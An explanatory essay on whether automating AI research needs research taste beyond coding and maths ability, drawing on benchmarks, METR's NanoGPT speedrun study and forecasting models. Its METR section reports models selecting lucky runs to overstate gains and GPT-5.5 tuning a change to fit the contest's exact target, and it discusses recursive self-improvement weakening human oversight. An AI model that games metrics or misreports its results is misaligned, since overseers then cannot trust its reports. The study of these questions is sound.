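# Does automating research take scientific intuition and common sense, or are coding and maths enough?

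## What do coding and maths tests measure, and what else does research involve?

Automating research means using artificial intelligence (AI) to do work that scientists otherwise do themselves, from choosing a question to interpreting the results of an experiment. AI developers are especially interested in automating AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of building better AI systems. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then produce text and computer code. A model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor, a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer) or the web is called an agent.

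Developers track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that systems can be compared on equal terms. The best-known benchmarks cover programming and mathematics, and scores on them have risen fast. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. People disagree about what such scores imply for research. Some think research is mostly code and careful reasoning, so a system that excels at both will soon manage the rest. Others think research also takes scientific intuition and common sense, which may not improve along with skill at code and proofs.

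The disagreement matters for safety. If AI systems can do AI research, they may produce stronger AI systems that do the next round of research, a loop called recursive self-improvement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Participants mainly worried that, in such a loop, people would oversee less of the research and have less time to notice and respond to new capabilities. They differed widely on how likely a runaway loop is, but most agreed that it is possible and worth preparing for. Research ability could also help with weapons development. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work, and a system that could plan experiments and find out why they failed would get an attacker past obstacles that now require trained people.

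### One cycle of AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research judgement, gives an example task in which a researcher must improve a small language model by choosing better training data. The model has about 33.5 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by commercial standards. It will learn from 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which the researcher must pick from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The model is scored by its loss on text it has never seen, and a lower loss is better. For each language, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. The final score is the plain average over the nine languages.

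Somebody had to choose the problem before any of this. Researchers can work on the training data, the model's architecture or the training procedure, and effort spent on one is taken from the others. Data can be a good choice. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how a team turned web crawls into a public training set by filtering them in several rounds and removing duplicates. Each step raised the scores of models trained on the result, but the team could not have known beforehand that it would.

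The next step is to form a hypothesis, and looking at the pool suggests more than one. Many pages are junk, such as cookie notices, navigation menus and spam, so filtering may help. The pool also has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, although every language counts equally in the score. Training on more Zulu might therefore lower the average loss, but the only way to do that is to show the model the same pages again.

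The first experiment that Jaffe and Sherburn write out is a baseline that tests neither idea. It gives every language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, filters nothing, and leaves all the training settings at their defaults. Training passes over the Zulu pages between four and five times. If the second run adds a filter and changes nothing else, the researcher can attribute the difference to the filter or to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also ask for the loss for each language separately, because an average can hide a gain in German that made the model worse at Zulu.

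The next step is writing and running the code, which a second AI agent does in TasteVal. It builds the selection of documents, launches the training program, watches for faults and scores the finished model. The work requires precision, but a good description leaves few research decisions to make.

If the filtered selection lowers the loss a little, the filter may have worked, but another shuffle of the same documents might also have produced a drop of that size. Or the filter may have removed mostly short pages, in which case the drop came from length, not quality. The strongest human experts who attempted TasteVal's tasks used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied from run to run, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that.

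Last, the researcher decides what to do next. The budget is 40 hours on a single H100, a processor for AI work, so applying a stricter filter leaves time for one fewer experiment with Zulu. Outside a test, the researcher could also decide that the data is good enough and work on something else.

### Which of these steps the tests exercise

SWE-bench, the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro, shows how a typical coding benchmark works. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) began with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular open-source programs written in Python. They kept the accepted changes that fixed a reported issue and came with new tests, then ran those tests before and after each fix. They discarded cases in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. For each task, the model receives the issue report, which averages 195 words, and the whole program, which averages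 438,000 lines. It succeeds if its edit to the program applies cleanly and passes all the relevant tests. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

This is a real test of understanding code. The human fix changes about 33 lines on average, and the model has to find the lines to change among hundreds of thousands. The task also involves some science, since tracing a fault means guessing at causes and ruling them out. But before the model starts, a user has already noticed the problem, a maintainer has accepted that it deserves fixing, and a contributor has written a test that specifies what a fix must achieve.

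The usual maths test is FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes 338 original problems. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. The model can reason at length and run short calculations before submitting a small Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. It gets one point or none. Working out how to approach such a problem may well take something like intuition. But the model is given the question, is told what form the answer takes, and can rely on an answer existing. It also does not have to interpret noisy data.

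| Step | In the training-data example | SWE-bench | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Work on data, not architecture | No; the issue report gives it | No; a mathematician gives it |
| Form a hypothesis | Junk pages hold the model back | Partly; guess the cause of a fault | Yes; guess which approach will work |
| Design an experiment | Equal shares and no filter, for comparison | Partly; small checks while debugging | Partly; trial calculations |
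| Write and run the code | Build the selection and train | Yes | Partly; short programs |
| Interpret the result | Tell a real gain from chance | Little; tests pass or fail | Little; calculations carry no noise |
| Decide what to do next | Stricter filter, more Zulu, or stop | Only within the task | Only within the task |

The gaps in the table follow from how benchmarks are scored. Both tests consist of verifiable tasks, which a program can check quickly and at little expense. Somebody must define success in advance, in a form a computer can apply, and make the definition hard to satisfy without doing the work. This is difficult even in programming. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the tasks' tests required details that the instructions never mentioned and so failed correct solutions, while others checked so little that an incomplete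 fix could pass. Epoch AI had to correct errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026.

A program can check an answer that was not known in advance. Epoch AI also keeps a set of unsolved problems, which rely on the fact that some mathematical objects are very hard to find but easy to recognise, as Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announces the set, gives the example of finding a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. A computer can test a candidate quickly, but no method known at the time of the announcement, including large-scale search, could find a solution. Because the problems need this kind of check, the set favours concrete objects. Much of it is combinatorics and number theory, and it leaves out the building of new theories, which has no such check.

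Toner and colleagues call work that resists this treatment "messy". A messy task may have a vague specification, depend on a lot of context, involve other people, or have an outcome that is hard to measure. They think AI evaluations drastically under-represent such tasks because clean tasks are easier to write and score. TasteVal is itself fairly clean. Its scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, and the paper lists this as one reason the test may overstate AI systems' abilities.

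Automatically scored tests can also measure judgement, however. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) presents 129 problems in computational biology, each with a messy dataset and a quantity to estimate. OpenAI simulated the data, so it knows the right answers. It also checked that plausible but mistaken analyses give wrong answers, and that reasonable differences in method do not. A model that misses a flaw in the data will usually get the answer wrong. Programs can therefore check more than code and proofs, although someone still has to plant the flaw and choose the question.

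### How Epoch AI divides the work

For Epoch AI's report *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers and engineers to describe their working days. Their answers fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communication, and studying other people's work.

Owen then sorted the tasks in the first four by how easily AI might take them over. Owen rated writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs as easier, and high-level planning and analysing results as harder because both require deep reasoning in new situations. The middle group included planning experiments in detail, making systems run efficiently, organising training across many processors, and improving a dataset, the running example above. All eight participants expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation.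 Owen notes that planning takes up relatively little of a researcher's time but that a project's productivity depends on it, so the share of hours AI can take over is a poor guide to how much of the progress it can produce.

Eight interviews from 2024 are thin evidence about what AI can do now, but their division of research work has lasted better than their forecasts, and others have built on it. Toner and colleagues separate the tasks of research engineers, mainly coding and keeping experiments running, from those of research scientists, such as proposing hypotheses and setting priorities. They arrange the tasks as a ladder that climbs from engineering through conducting experiments and ideation to strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two rungs. The two roles also overlap, since the same person can both read off a result and work out why it is surprising.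 Toner and colleagues give the analysis of results to engineers when they map Owen's areas onto the two roles, but elsewhere they count interpreting an unexpected result as work for scientists.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks. It is named after O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. The tasks fall into six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each task has a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI says the ratings are its authors' own impressions. The list is meant to guard against what Epoch AI calls streetlighting, in which forecasters extend whichever trend is easiest to measure. It at least lets readers see which parts of the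 job a rising test score covers.

### Code understanding, scientific intuition and common sense

The debate is about three kinds of ability. Code understanding is the ability to read, write and repair programs and to predict what they will do. It includes turning a description of an experiment into code that runs successfully. Coding benchmarks measure much of this ability.

Knowing what to try and what a result means takes scientific reasoning and intuition. Researchers can set out their reasoning as an argument, such as the case for changing only one thing between two runs. They rely on intuition when arguments don't settle the choice, such as when five filters all look defensible.

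Common sense is ordinary knowledge that competent people use without being told. In the training-data example, someone without a science degree could notice that a 35-hour run uses almost all of a 40-hour budget, or that a loss close to zero probably means the test text has leaked into the training set. An agent could have common sense without a scientist's intuition, or the reverse, so whether AI systems still lack one is a separate question from whether they lack the other.

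AI researchers usually call intuition "research taste", but they define the term differently. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah (2021) describes it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In an interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah also includes choosing good ways to approach a problem, and contrasts taste with technique, such as a chemist's skill in handling pipettes or an AI researcher's skill in training models. Other researchers use the term for every open-ended decision in a project, including which oddities in the data to investigate. They distinguish strategic taste, which is choosing what to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to do it.

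The distinction matters because researchers get feedback on the two kinds of choice at different speeds. They can often tell within hours or days that an experiment was badly designed. Olah points out that testing whether a research idea was good can take months, so a researcher gets feedback on only a few ideas a year.

Definitions written for measurement are similar. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. TasteVal leaves out problem selection and covers only the rest, which they call experimental taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) is closer to the strategic end, covering judgements about what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. In GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI describes taste as "chains of judgment calls" made during an analysis. The analyst has to work out which questions the data are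 good enough to answer, whether an early check calls for a different statistical model, and when to abandon the original plan. A wrong call early on can spoil all the later steps, even if they are done carefully.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face among thousands, for example, without being able to say how. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and thought that science depends on it and that scientists learn it largely through apprenticeship. If he was right, papers and textbooks leave out part of what a good researcher knows, and a system that learned only from text would miss it.

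Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who was also a founder of AI research, concluded that intuition is nothing more than recognition: a cue in the situation calls up something from memory, and with it an answer. In 1973 he and William Chase had reported that a strong chess player could rebuild a position from a real game after looking at it for a few seconds, far better than a beginner could. Most of that advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random, because the expert relied on a large store of familiar patterns. If Simon was right, a machine that has met enough cases could have intuition too. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein added in 2009 that intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and the learner finds out whether the guesses were right. Choosing research problems meets those conditions poorly, for people as well as machines,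 because it offers only a few lessons a year.

Polanyi and Simon were both concerned with how a mind arrives at its choices. Whether a machine has intuition in the way humans do is a question about its inner workings, and perhaps about experience. An experiment can settle the separate question of whether the machine's choices are as good as those that human intuition produces. Chess programs beat the world's best players long ago, though they did it by searching through millions of positions, which no grandmaster does.

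TasteVal measures how efficient a model's research choices are, not how the model reaches them. Human experts and AI models direct the same coding agent, which is not told whether a human or a model is directing it, and the benchmark compares how much computing each needs. If an expert takes 20 hours of processor time to reach a given score and a model takes 10, the model's choices were twice as efficient. Knowing how a model reached its good choices would still have some practical use, because it would help predict whether the model will keep making them on problems unlike those in the test.

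## Why might automated research need more than coding and maths?

Measuring a researcher's choices separately from the code only matters if good code cannot make up for poor choices. The usual first argument that it cannot is that once AI makes coding fast, the rest of the work limits how fast research can go. Another is that experiments cost too much to waste on bad ideas, and a third is that many research goals cannot be checked automatically. There are serious objections to all three arguments.

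### Bottlenecks

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, pointed out that the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the total time. He was discussing computers with many processors, but the rule, known as Amdahl's law, holds for any job whose steps follow one another. If a part takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

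Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on coding. An AI system that codes a hundred times faster cuts the coding to half an hour but leaves the other 50 hours unchanged, so the project takes 50.5 hours, a speedup of about 2. If coding had taken 90 of the 100 hours, the project would take 10.9 hours, a speedup of about 9. Even instant coding would only raise these speedups to exactly 2 and 10.

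This arithmetic supports an argument about research taste only if choosing and interpreting experiments takes a substantial share of the time, AI speeds it up much less than coding, and a project cannot skip it. The share is hard to estimate. Owen's interviews for Epoch AI suggested that planning takes up relatively little of a researcher's day. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, heard a different account from two of the most prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 processors. Both spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Once an idea worked, finishing it was usually quick. One late record took about ten minutes, though its author called that unusual. The same contributor spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and chatting about ideas, while METR estimates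 that everybody's direct work on all 82 records came to about 1,650 hours. Failed ideas involve coding too, so the interviews don't provide a value for *p*, but writing code does not seem to have held these two contributors back.

The usual reply is that Amdahl's law assumes the job stays the same. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, objected in 1988 that people who get faster computers tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Researchers could respond to faster coding in a similar way. A team that used to spend a day arguing about which of five data filters to try can have an agent build all five and compare them, so testing replaces some of the judgement. The slow part may also get faster. If AI did the remaining 50 hours of work in the example five times faster, the project would take 10.5 hours, and the speedup would rise from 2 to about 9.5.

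Amdahl's law therefore gives the maximum speedup at one moment, and that maximum rises as AI takes over more of the steps. But the limit still applies in the meantime, and how far a team can get around it by reorganising its work depends on what the extra tests cost. Trying five filters, for example, means paying for five training runs.

### When experiments are scarce

AI companies use most of their research computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%. When every processor is already busy, an agent that writes experiments faster only makes the queue longer. To get more out of the same machines, the team has to pick experiments that are more likely to produce useful results.

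Suppose, as an invented example, that testing an idea takes 100 GPU-hours, which could be one AI processor running for 100 hours. If one idea in 20 works, a team uses 2,000 GPU-hours per success on average. A team with better judgement, whose ideas work one time in 10, uses 1,000. With 10,000 GPU-hours a month, the better judgement raises the average number of successes from five to ten, as much as doubling the team's computing would. These numbers would stay the same if an agent wrote in a minute the code that used to take a day.

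The example slightly understates how much coding skill can help. A skilled programmer might rewrite the test to run in 50 GPU-hours, which would halve the compute needed per success, just as better judgement would. So the argument counts against the idea that writing code *faster* is enough, but less strongly against the idea that writing better code is.

Jaffe and Sherburn use the same reasoning when they treat taste as a multiplier on computing. In their account, doubling a researcher's taste halves the time needed on one processor. It does not necessarily let a laboratory manage with half as many processors, because more time lets a researcher learn from more rounds of results, while more processors only allow more experiments in each round.

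The argument also depends on how easily thinking can replace computing. If AI labour could replace experiments, for instance by working out which ones would fail without running them, a shortage of processors would matter less. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu used changes in relative prices to try to estimate how readily AI companies can substitute between labour and computing. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

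Others reply that judgement hardly matters when tests take little time or money and a program can score them. AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in 2025, is one example. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic check scores each version, and the system builds further changes on the best ones. According to Google figures cited by Cunningham and Shetty (2026) in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, AlphaEvolve made an important piece of the Gemini models' training code 23% faster and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources by scheduling jobs better.

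Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, got a similar result on a small scale in March 2026 with an agent that worked on the training code for a model the size of GPT-2. In about two days the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped and could be combined, which together cut training time by about 11%. Only one change in 35 helped, a lower rate than either team's in the invented example. But each test took about five minutes on a single H100, so each success took roughly three GPU-hours instead of 2,000. When tests take so little compute, an agent can make progress even with poor judgement.

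### How far cheap search can go

Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, wanted to explain why agents can improve programs that experts have already worked over and still not replace the experts. In their model, the possible improvements to a program are apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples but pick slowly. An agent picks faster for the same money, but only up to a certain height. The share of apples still on the tree is

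*λ* · exp(−*h* − *a*) + (1 − *λ*) · exp(−*h*)

Here *λ* is the share of apples within the agent's reach, *h* is the money that goes to people multiplied by the rate at which they find apples, and *a* is the same product for the agent. People and the agent both pick the low apples, so *h* and *a* shrink the left-hand term. Only people pick the high apples, so the right-hand term contains *h* but not *a*.

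Suppose a tree has 100 apples, the agent can reach 40 of them, and each unit of money adds 1 to *a* or 0.1 to *h*. After one unit, the agent working alone has picked 25 apples, and people working alone have picked about 10. After five units, the agent has 40 and people have 39. After ten, the agent still has 40 and people have 63. Running the agent a second time adds almost nothing, while a second round of human work adds 24 apples.

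The best plan is to use both the agent and people, spending on the agent until another unit of money would bring in more apples if it went to people. In this example, that happens after about 1.8 units, when the agent has picked 33 of its 40 apples.

The model implies that each new generation of agents produces a one-off jump, after which people carry on at their old pace, whereas most earlier models of AI-assisted research imply a lasting acceleration. The model also implies that an agent will do well on code that only people have optimised and badly on code that a similar agent has already optimised. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate the reach of agents in March 2026 from the evidence, giving about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

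They also give a version in which picking apples makes the next agent taller. Progress then continues without people if the apples are dense enough just above the agent's current reach. Each extra ten centimetres of height must bring in enough apples to make the next agent more than ten centimetres taller. If most of the remaining improvements are much harder to find than the ones agents can find now, growth stops.

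Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as whatever an agent can find, so their model doesn't explain what puts an apple out of reach. The obstacle could be a lack of taste, but it could also be slow feedback or giving up too early. The model assumes a limited reach and only works out the consequences, so Iyer goes too far in *Does AI speed up research?* by taking it to imply that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas.

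METR tested the assumption in July 2026 with agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. In the apple example, the expenditure horizon is about five units.

METR first estimated the cost of human progress. It asked contributors how long their records had taken and had a language model estimate the work behind the rest, arriving at about 16 hours for each 1% cut in training time, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost hardly changed as contributors cut the training time from three minutes to a minute and a half, although one would expect improvements to get more expensive as the easy ones run out. METR then gave six models the record program of March 2026, which finished training in about 86 seconds.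 Each model had five days and a budget of about $10,000, which covered both its own running costs and the processors for its experiments.

When METR reran the final programs from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, their apparent gains disappeared. Both models had selected lucky runs, and their expenditure horizon was zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. At METR's price, people would have achieved a speedup of about 4% for $10,000.

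The dollar figures depend heavily on that price, which METR knows only roughly. It recalculated the horizons of the two best models with a lower and a higher one:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The results fit the apple-picking model fairly well, though not exactly. The newer agents made quick gains and then slowed down, but each doubling of the budget still brought a roughly similar further gain, at least into the thousands of dollars. METR also thinks its set-up wasted money. The agents had 32 processors available the whole time, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. A more efficient set-up would reach the same speedup for less money, but METR doubts that it would reach a much larger one. The starting program also contained at least one improvement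 from an earlier AI system, so some of the easy gains had already been made. METR compared people with agents working alone, so the test did not measure what a person could do with an agent's help.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best models' ideas and estimated that about 70% were good enough to accept. Those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 had produced about 650 variants of the program, most of which changed only the settings of the same few parameters. But it had also timed the steps of training, noticed that loading the data was slow, and rewritten that part, which the maintainer thought was the "coolest" change.

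Cheap search with automatic checking can therefore find real improvements in code that many people have already optimised. In this test it ran short of improvements while people were still finding them at a steady rate, and the people's advantage did not come from computing power. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on processors for all their records, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." So a shortage of good ideas can limit progress even where experiments are cheap, and the case for taste does not depend only on computing being scarce.

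### Goals that no program can check

GPT-5.5 made one of the changes that the maintainer would reject. The change stopped training part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The program finished sooner, but the trick fits this exact target so closely that it is of little use anywhere else. The contest's clock measures only how fast a program reaches the target, so somebody had to judge whether the change was worth having.

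METR accepts that many parts of AI research do not consist of maximising an existing metric. Even where a metric exists, a company may have to spend millions of dollars on training to find out whether a change to the main training stage helps a leading model. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with work that is cheap to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, than with designing new architectures.

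Developers improve models at code and maths largely by training them on tasks that a program can score. If a program can't score the most important choices in research, this training will improve those choices less, and a model could become an excellent programmer while its judgement lags behind. Benchmarks that test a whole project would tend to hide this gap, because a model that programs better can score higher even if its ideas are no better.

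Jaffe and Sherburn criticise tests that mix research taste with implementation, which includes running experiments as well as writing and debugging code. They cite a 2026 paper by Yilin Huang for this distinction. If a system can be good at one and bad at the other, researchers need to measure taste while holding the quality of the code fixed, as TasteVal does.

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, plays down the distinction between scientific intuition and technical skill in *Automating AI Research*. Clark thinks most AI research is routine engineering, in which researchers take a working system, train it with more data or computing power, fix what breaks and scale it up again. A new idea on the level of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, comes along only occasionally. Intuition helps researchers decide which settings to vary in an experiment, but Clark points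 out that a program can make that choice too. AI systems are already very good at engineering, so even an uncreative system could keep improving AI, though more slowly than one with ideas of its own.

In May 2026 Clark estimated a 60% or greater chance that AI research and development could go ahead with no people involved by the end of 2028. As part of the evidence, Clark cites a test in which Anthropic asks its models to speed up the training of a small language model on an ordinary processor. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

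The history of the NanoGPT speedrun partly supports Clark. In an April analysis, METR (2026) graded the 77 records up to March 2026 by the depth of the idea behind each one. Together the records made training 31 times faster. Shallow or moderate ideas account for a speedup of about 21 times and, since speedups multiply, deeper ideas account for a further factor of only about 1.5. One record gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released software library.

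But somebody had to invent what was in that library. Only one of the first 20 speedrun records relied on an idea that originated in the contest, because early contributors were mostly catching up with published research. A third of the later records did, as contributors had used up much of that research and had to invent more themselves. Engineering can look routine while there are other people's ideas to draw on, and the companies at the front of AI research presumably have fewer to borrow.

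Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR graded none of the four as deep, but this is too small a sample to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, because a random handful of recent human records would get similar grades. One agent found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. It is unclear how much the people directed these agents, or how many attempts failed before the successful ones.

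Clark quotes Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. If those were shares of a researcher's time, Amdahl's law would allow a hundredfold speedup from automating the perspiration alone, which would greatly weaken the bottleneck argument. But the last 1% would still need a person, and Clark is forecasting research done without people. Clark grants that AI cannot yet come up with radical new ideas and that nobody knows how much of research, as opposed to engineering, it can take over, but expects that models may become creative enough as they grow.

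Herbie Bradley, another AI researcher, doubts on current evidence that models will get that far. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Bradley expects models to take over the work of junior research scientists, but not the work that needs taste and creativity or the job of building a long-term research agenda. Building such an agenda means identifying something the field is missing and breaking it down into advances that people can realistically make. Few of the tests that Clark cites come close to requiring this.

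Even if taste matters, machines may be able to learn it. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that taste depends mainly on training data and on how much a learner gets out of each example, as Iyer reports. On this view, taste is partly a quick sense that an oddity in the results is important, and partly the knowledge to judge whether an explanation is plausible. One of the NanoGPT contributors works in much this way, looking through a trained model's parameters for anything strange, such as a value that has gone to zero, then forming a hypothesis about it. A machine could in principle learn to do the same from enough examples.

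Iyer objects that developers cannot easily create those examples for choosing research problems, because nobody can rerun a field's history to see where a different idea would have led. The objection is weaker for choosing experiments. A small training run produces results within hours, and in TasteVal the best model already chooses experiments more efficiently than the best human expert. If taste can be learned, models may well learn the part with quick feedback years before the rest.

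### How two forecasting models represent taste

To predict how far AI will speed up its own development, forecasters have to turn these assumptions into equations. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats taste as a separate ability. It starts with the length of the coding tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, and extends the trend to the point where AI could replace a project's entire coding staff. This projection allows for slower growth in computing and labour, and for the help that AI gives to the people who build it.

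Once coding is fully automated, the pace of research depends largely on AI's research taste. Better taste increases what a project learns from each experiment. Better coding lets the project run experiments faster, but available computing power limits how many it can run, so further improvements in coding matter less and less. This stage ends when AI has the taste of the best human researcher and can do all the research itself. How long that takes depends mostly on how good AI's taste is at the start and how quickly it improves.

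The model then contains a feedback loop in which AI systems with better taste get more out of each experiment, so they sooner produce systems with even better taste. Meanwhile, ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even without more computing power or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". If taste improves more slowly, the acceleration fades until more computing power becomes available.

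When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend in taste into this model, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that TasteVal reflects research at the leading companies and that the recent trend will continue. But it shows how much the forecast depends on an ability that nobody could measure well when the model came out. The AI Futures Project itself says that many of the model's other numbers are intuitive guesses. The model also leaves out the possibility that projects with abundant AI labour could get around a shortage of computing by reorganising around research that needs fewer experiments.

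METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes its forecast with a model that does not treat research taste and software engineering as separate skills. The author therefore uses the model to predict when AI will take over research, but not how fast progress would be afterwards.

Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Taste is not a variable in the model, but it is one possible reason for the loop to weaken. Each of the loop's two links has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the output changes when the input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the two elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues then add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which partly reflects how much harder ideas become to find.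 If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even without growth in the number of researchers or the supply of computing, and if it is below 1, growth gradually slows.

As an invented example, suppose that 1% better algorithms directly raise the pace of improvement by 0.5%. They also make AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability raises the pace by another 0.8%. The total effect is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9, which is below 1, so growth slows. If the 0.8 were 1.2, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

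A lack of taste can lower that middle number. If agents can do only some parts of research, people become the bottleneck for the rest, and making the agents more capable helps less and less. By Amdahl's law, the drop can be steep. In the project where coding is half the work, a 1% gain in coding speed at first speeds up the whole project by about 0.5%. Once coding is a hundred times faster, another 1% adds only about 0.01%. A loop that starts above 1 can therefore fall below 1.

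Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar effect within training. Suppose training requires two procedures, the total compute is the sum of what each uses, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may accelerate for a while, but the other procedure eventually accounts for nearly all the compute, and the acceleration stops. They call this a growth spurt. If AI is better at the parts of research that are easy to check, those parts alone could produce a burst of rapid progress, which would not be evidence that AI had learned to do the rest.

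They also distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. Only the narrow ones contribute to the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. An AI system could in principle accelerate AI research while remaining poor at most work that is hard to check. A lack of common sense may therefore not hold AI research back, because an ability can be important almost everywhere else and still contribute little to finding better algorithms.

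To compare the model with reality, Cunningham and colleagues measure general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. Both numbers are very uncertain. Engineers may also be reporting mainly how much faster they code, in which case the gain for research as a whole would be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish more direct measures, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces.

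## What do AI's results in mathematics show about intuition?

Mathematics provides the best evidence that skill at tests can develop into research ability. In 2024 AI systems were still competing with gifted school students, and by the end of 2026 they had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If models gain research taste along with technical skill, it should show in these results, because people rarely solve a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades unless they can tell a promising approach from a hopeless one.

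### From contests to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems a year. Google DeepMind's AI performed at silver-medal level on the 2024 problems, according to a timeline by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026), Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, says the AI missed gold because of the mix of problems. AI could solve olympiad geometry in seconds, mostly by brute force, but two of the 2024 problems were in combinatorics, which is more like solving puzzles and harder to train for. Models reached gold-medal level a year later.

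Olympiad problems have short solutions that the setters already know. The Erdős problems, a list of more than 1,100 questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, include hundreds that nobody has solved. In late 2025 a system called Aristotle proved a weaker version of a problem on the list that had been open for nearly 30 years. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list's website, pointed out that the proof was short and relatively easy, as Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025).

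By March 2026 AI had helped to solve about 50 of the problems. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medalist, discussed them that month in *Terence Tao*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Almost all 50 had attracted hardly any earlier work, and a typical solution combined an obscure technique with a known result. When people ran AI tools systematically over the whole list, the tools solved only 1 or 2% of the problems they tried, but the public mostly heard about the successes.

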